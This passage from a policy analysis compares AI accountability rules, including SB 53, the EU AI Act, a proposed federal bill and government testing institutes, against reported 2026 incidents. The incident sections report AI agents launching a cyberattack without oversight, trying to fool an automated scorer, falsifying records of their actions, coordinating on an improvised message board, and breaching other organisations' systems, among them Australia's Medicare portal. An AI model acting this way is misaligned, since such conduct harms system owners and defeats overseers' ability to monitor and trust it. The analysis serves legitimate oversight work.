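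The accord also leaves open how companies should handle conflicts of interest. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then assesses them. The federal bill would bar a yearly auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and require officials to write conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers.

Still, the bill might cover nobody until 2028, while the accord already covers six companies, including Meta, which rejected the EU code. The accord may also make legislation easier, because the companies signed a text accepting that governments might eventually turn these measures into law, and a company that already has an auditor will find it harder to argue that auditors are impractical.

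### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for their governments. They have advantages over private evaluators because they can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks and don't need a developer's money. But they depend mostly on agreements with developers for access to closed models.

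Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. The new terms reflect the priorities of the Commerce secretary and the president's AI plan, so a policy change could alter what CAISI tests even if the companies remained willing to cooperate.

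An executive order of 2 June added a voluntary arrangement for national security agencies to see the models most capable of hacking before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) stresses that the arrangement gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. But ten days later the government restricted Fable 5 through a separate directive. A developer can reasonably question how voluntary early access is when the government receiving it can restrict models by other means.

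A different complaint is that the public can't see the terms. In September a group of AI policy organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework behind the June order. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Some test results have to stay secret, but the rules for choosing models and handling disagreements don't obviously need to.

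AISI has no statutory power to demand a model either. If a developer gives AISI too little time, the institute can decline to give an opinion but cannot delay the launch. Both institutes have more freedom with open-weight models, which they can download. For example, they published a detailed account of Kimi K3's hacking ability without depending on its Chinese developer for access.

The June draft of the federal legislation would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law, so an official could not abolish it on their own. But testers also need a right of access to the models and enough time to test them. The European Commission has a right of access, but it needs its own technical experts to make much use of it.

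### Two incidents that tested the rules

Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly. The law lists four kinds:

| Kind of incident under SB 53 | How it applies to the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gets at a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury | No known theft of weights and no reported injury |
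| A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, but with no reported harm on this scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but with no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | Arguable |

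The last row is less clear than the other three. The agents tried to fool an automated scorer, and METR found that some had falsified records of their actions. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer may not apply. California would still have to show that the deception subverted OpenAI's controls or monitoring and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could plausibly argue that it did not. The developer also makes this judgement first, and if it decides that it has nothing to report, the state may never learn that a report might have been required.

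The federal bill would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even if no one is killed or injured. It would also shorten the deadline for reports from 15 days to 72 hours. OpenAI's staff connected a security alert to the agents' improvised message board on 27 June. If that had counted as loss of control under the bill, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by 30 June, more than a week before the attack. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI might have argued that agents exchanging messages during a test were still under control.

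After the attack, the Under Secretary could also have ordered an extra assessment. A licensed verifier with a right of access to records and staff could have examined why OpenAI let the test continue.

In the other incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". The people responsible for the portal went about three months without a warning from OpenAI that they should check what the agent had reached and whether someone else could get in the same way.

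SB 53 would not have helped Australia, since nobody appears to have been hurt. The federal bill might have required OpenAI to report the incident confidentially to the US Commerce Department. Participating state attorneys general could have received a copy, and Congress would have received anonymised totals once a year. The bill's reporting rules do not require a developer to notify the owner of a system its agents have entered, so Australia would still have relied on OpenAI or American officials to tell it.

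A duty to notify the victim would be simpler than most of the bill and would reveal few secrets about how a model works. It would also have a clear trigger, because it is usually easier for a company to establish that its agent entered someone else's computer than to decide whether a catastrophe has become materially more likely. Such cases are no longer rare. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

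The US rules may have changed since then. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reported in October that, after an Anthropic model accessed government networks, the White House had required AI companies to report and fix security incidents. The account is hard to rely on without an official text, and it describes the penalties as unclear.

### Which parts of accountability the rules supply

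Under Bovens's definition, a company is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can question it and judge its answers, and may face consequences. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do the most to make companies explain themselves. They also provide for penalties, although $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue. They do much less to give outsiders the power to question companies. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal models, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect those models or interview staff. The Attorney General could demand evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

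The EU AI Act includes all three parts. The Commission can request documents, examine the model and impose a fine. For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the fine could reach $600 million. The code makes the explanation more detailed and brings in outside testers. But much of the information goes to the Commission, not the public, so outsiders have to judge the Commission by what it chooses to investigate.

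The FRONTIER Act would also supply all three parts, and would have specialists do more of the questioning. Its weak point is that the Commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would license the verifiers and rule on redactions. An administration that thought AI firms should police themselves could appoint someone who rarely used these powers. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue.

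Under the Accord, a company explains itself mainly to its own board. This has some value because an independent committee can ask hard questions and dismiss executives, but the directors also have a duty to the company. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, but the public can't react to an auditor's findings if nobody publishes them.

CAISI and AISI have the expertise to judge whether a developer's account of a model is convincing, but the developer doesn't have to give them one, and they can't penalise it for a bad answer. A law that gave them a right of access, or required the developer to answer their questions before a release, would use expertise that both governments have already paid for.
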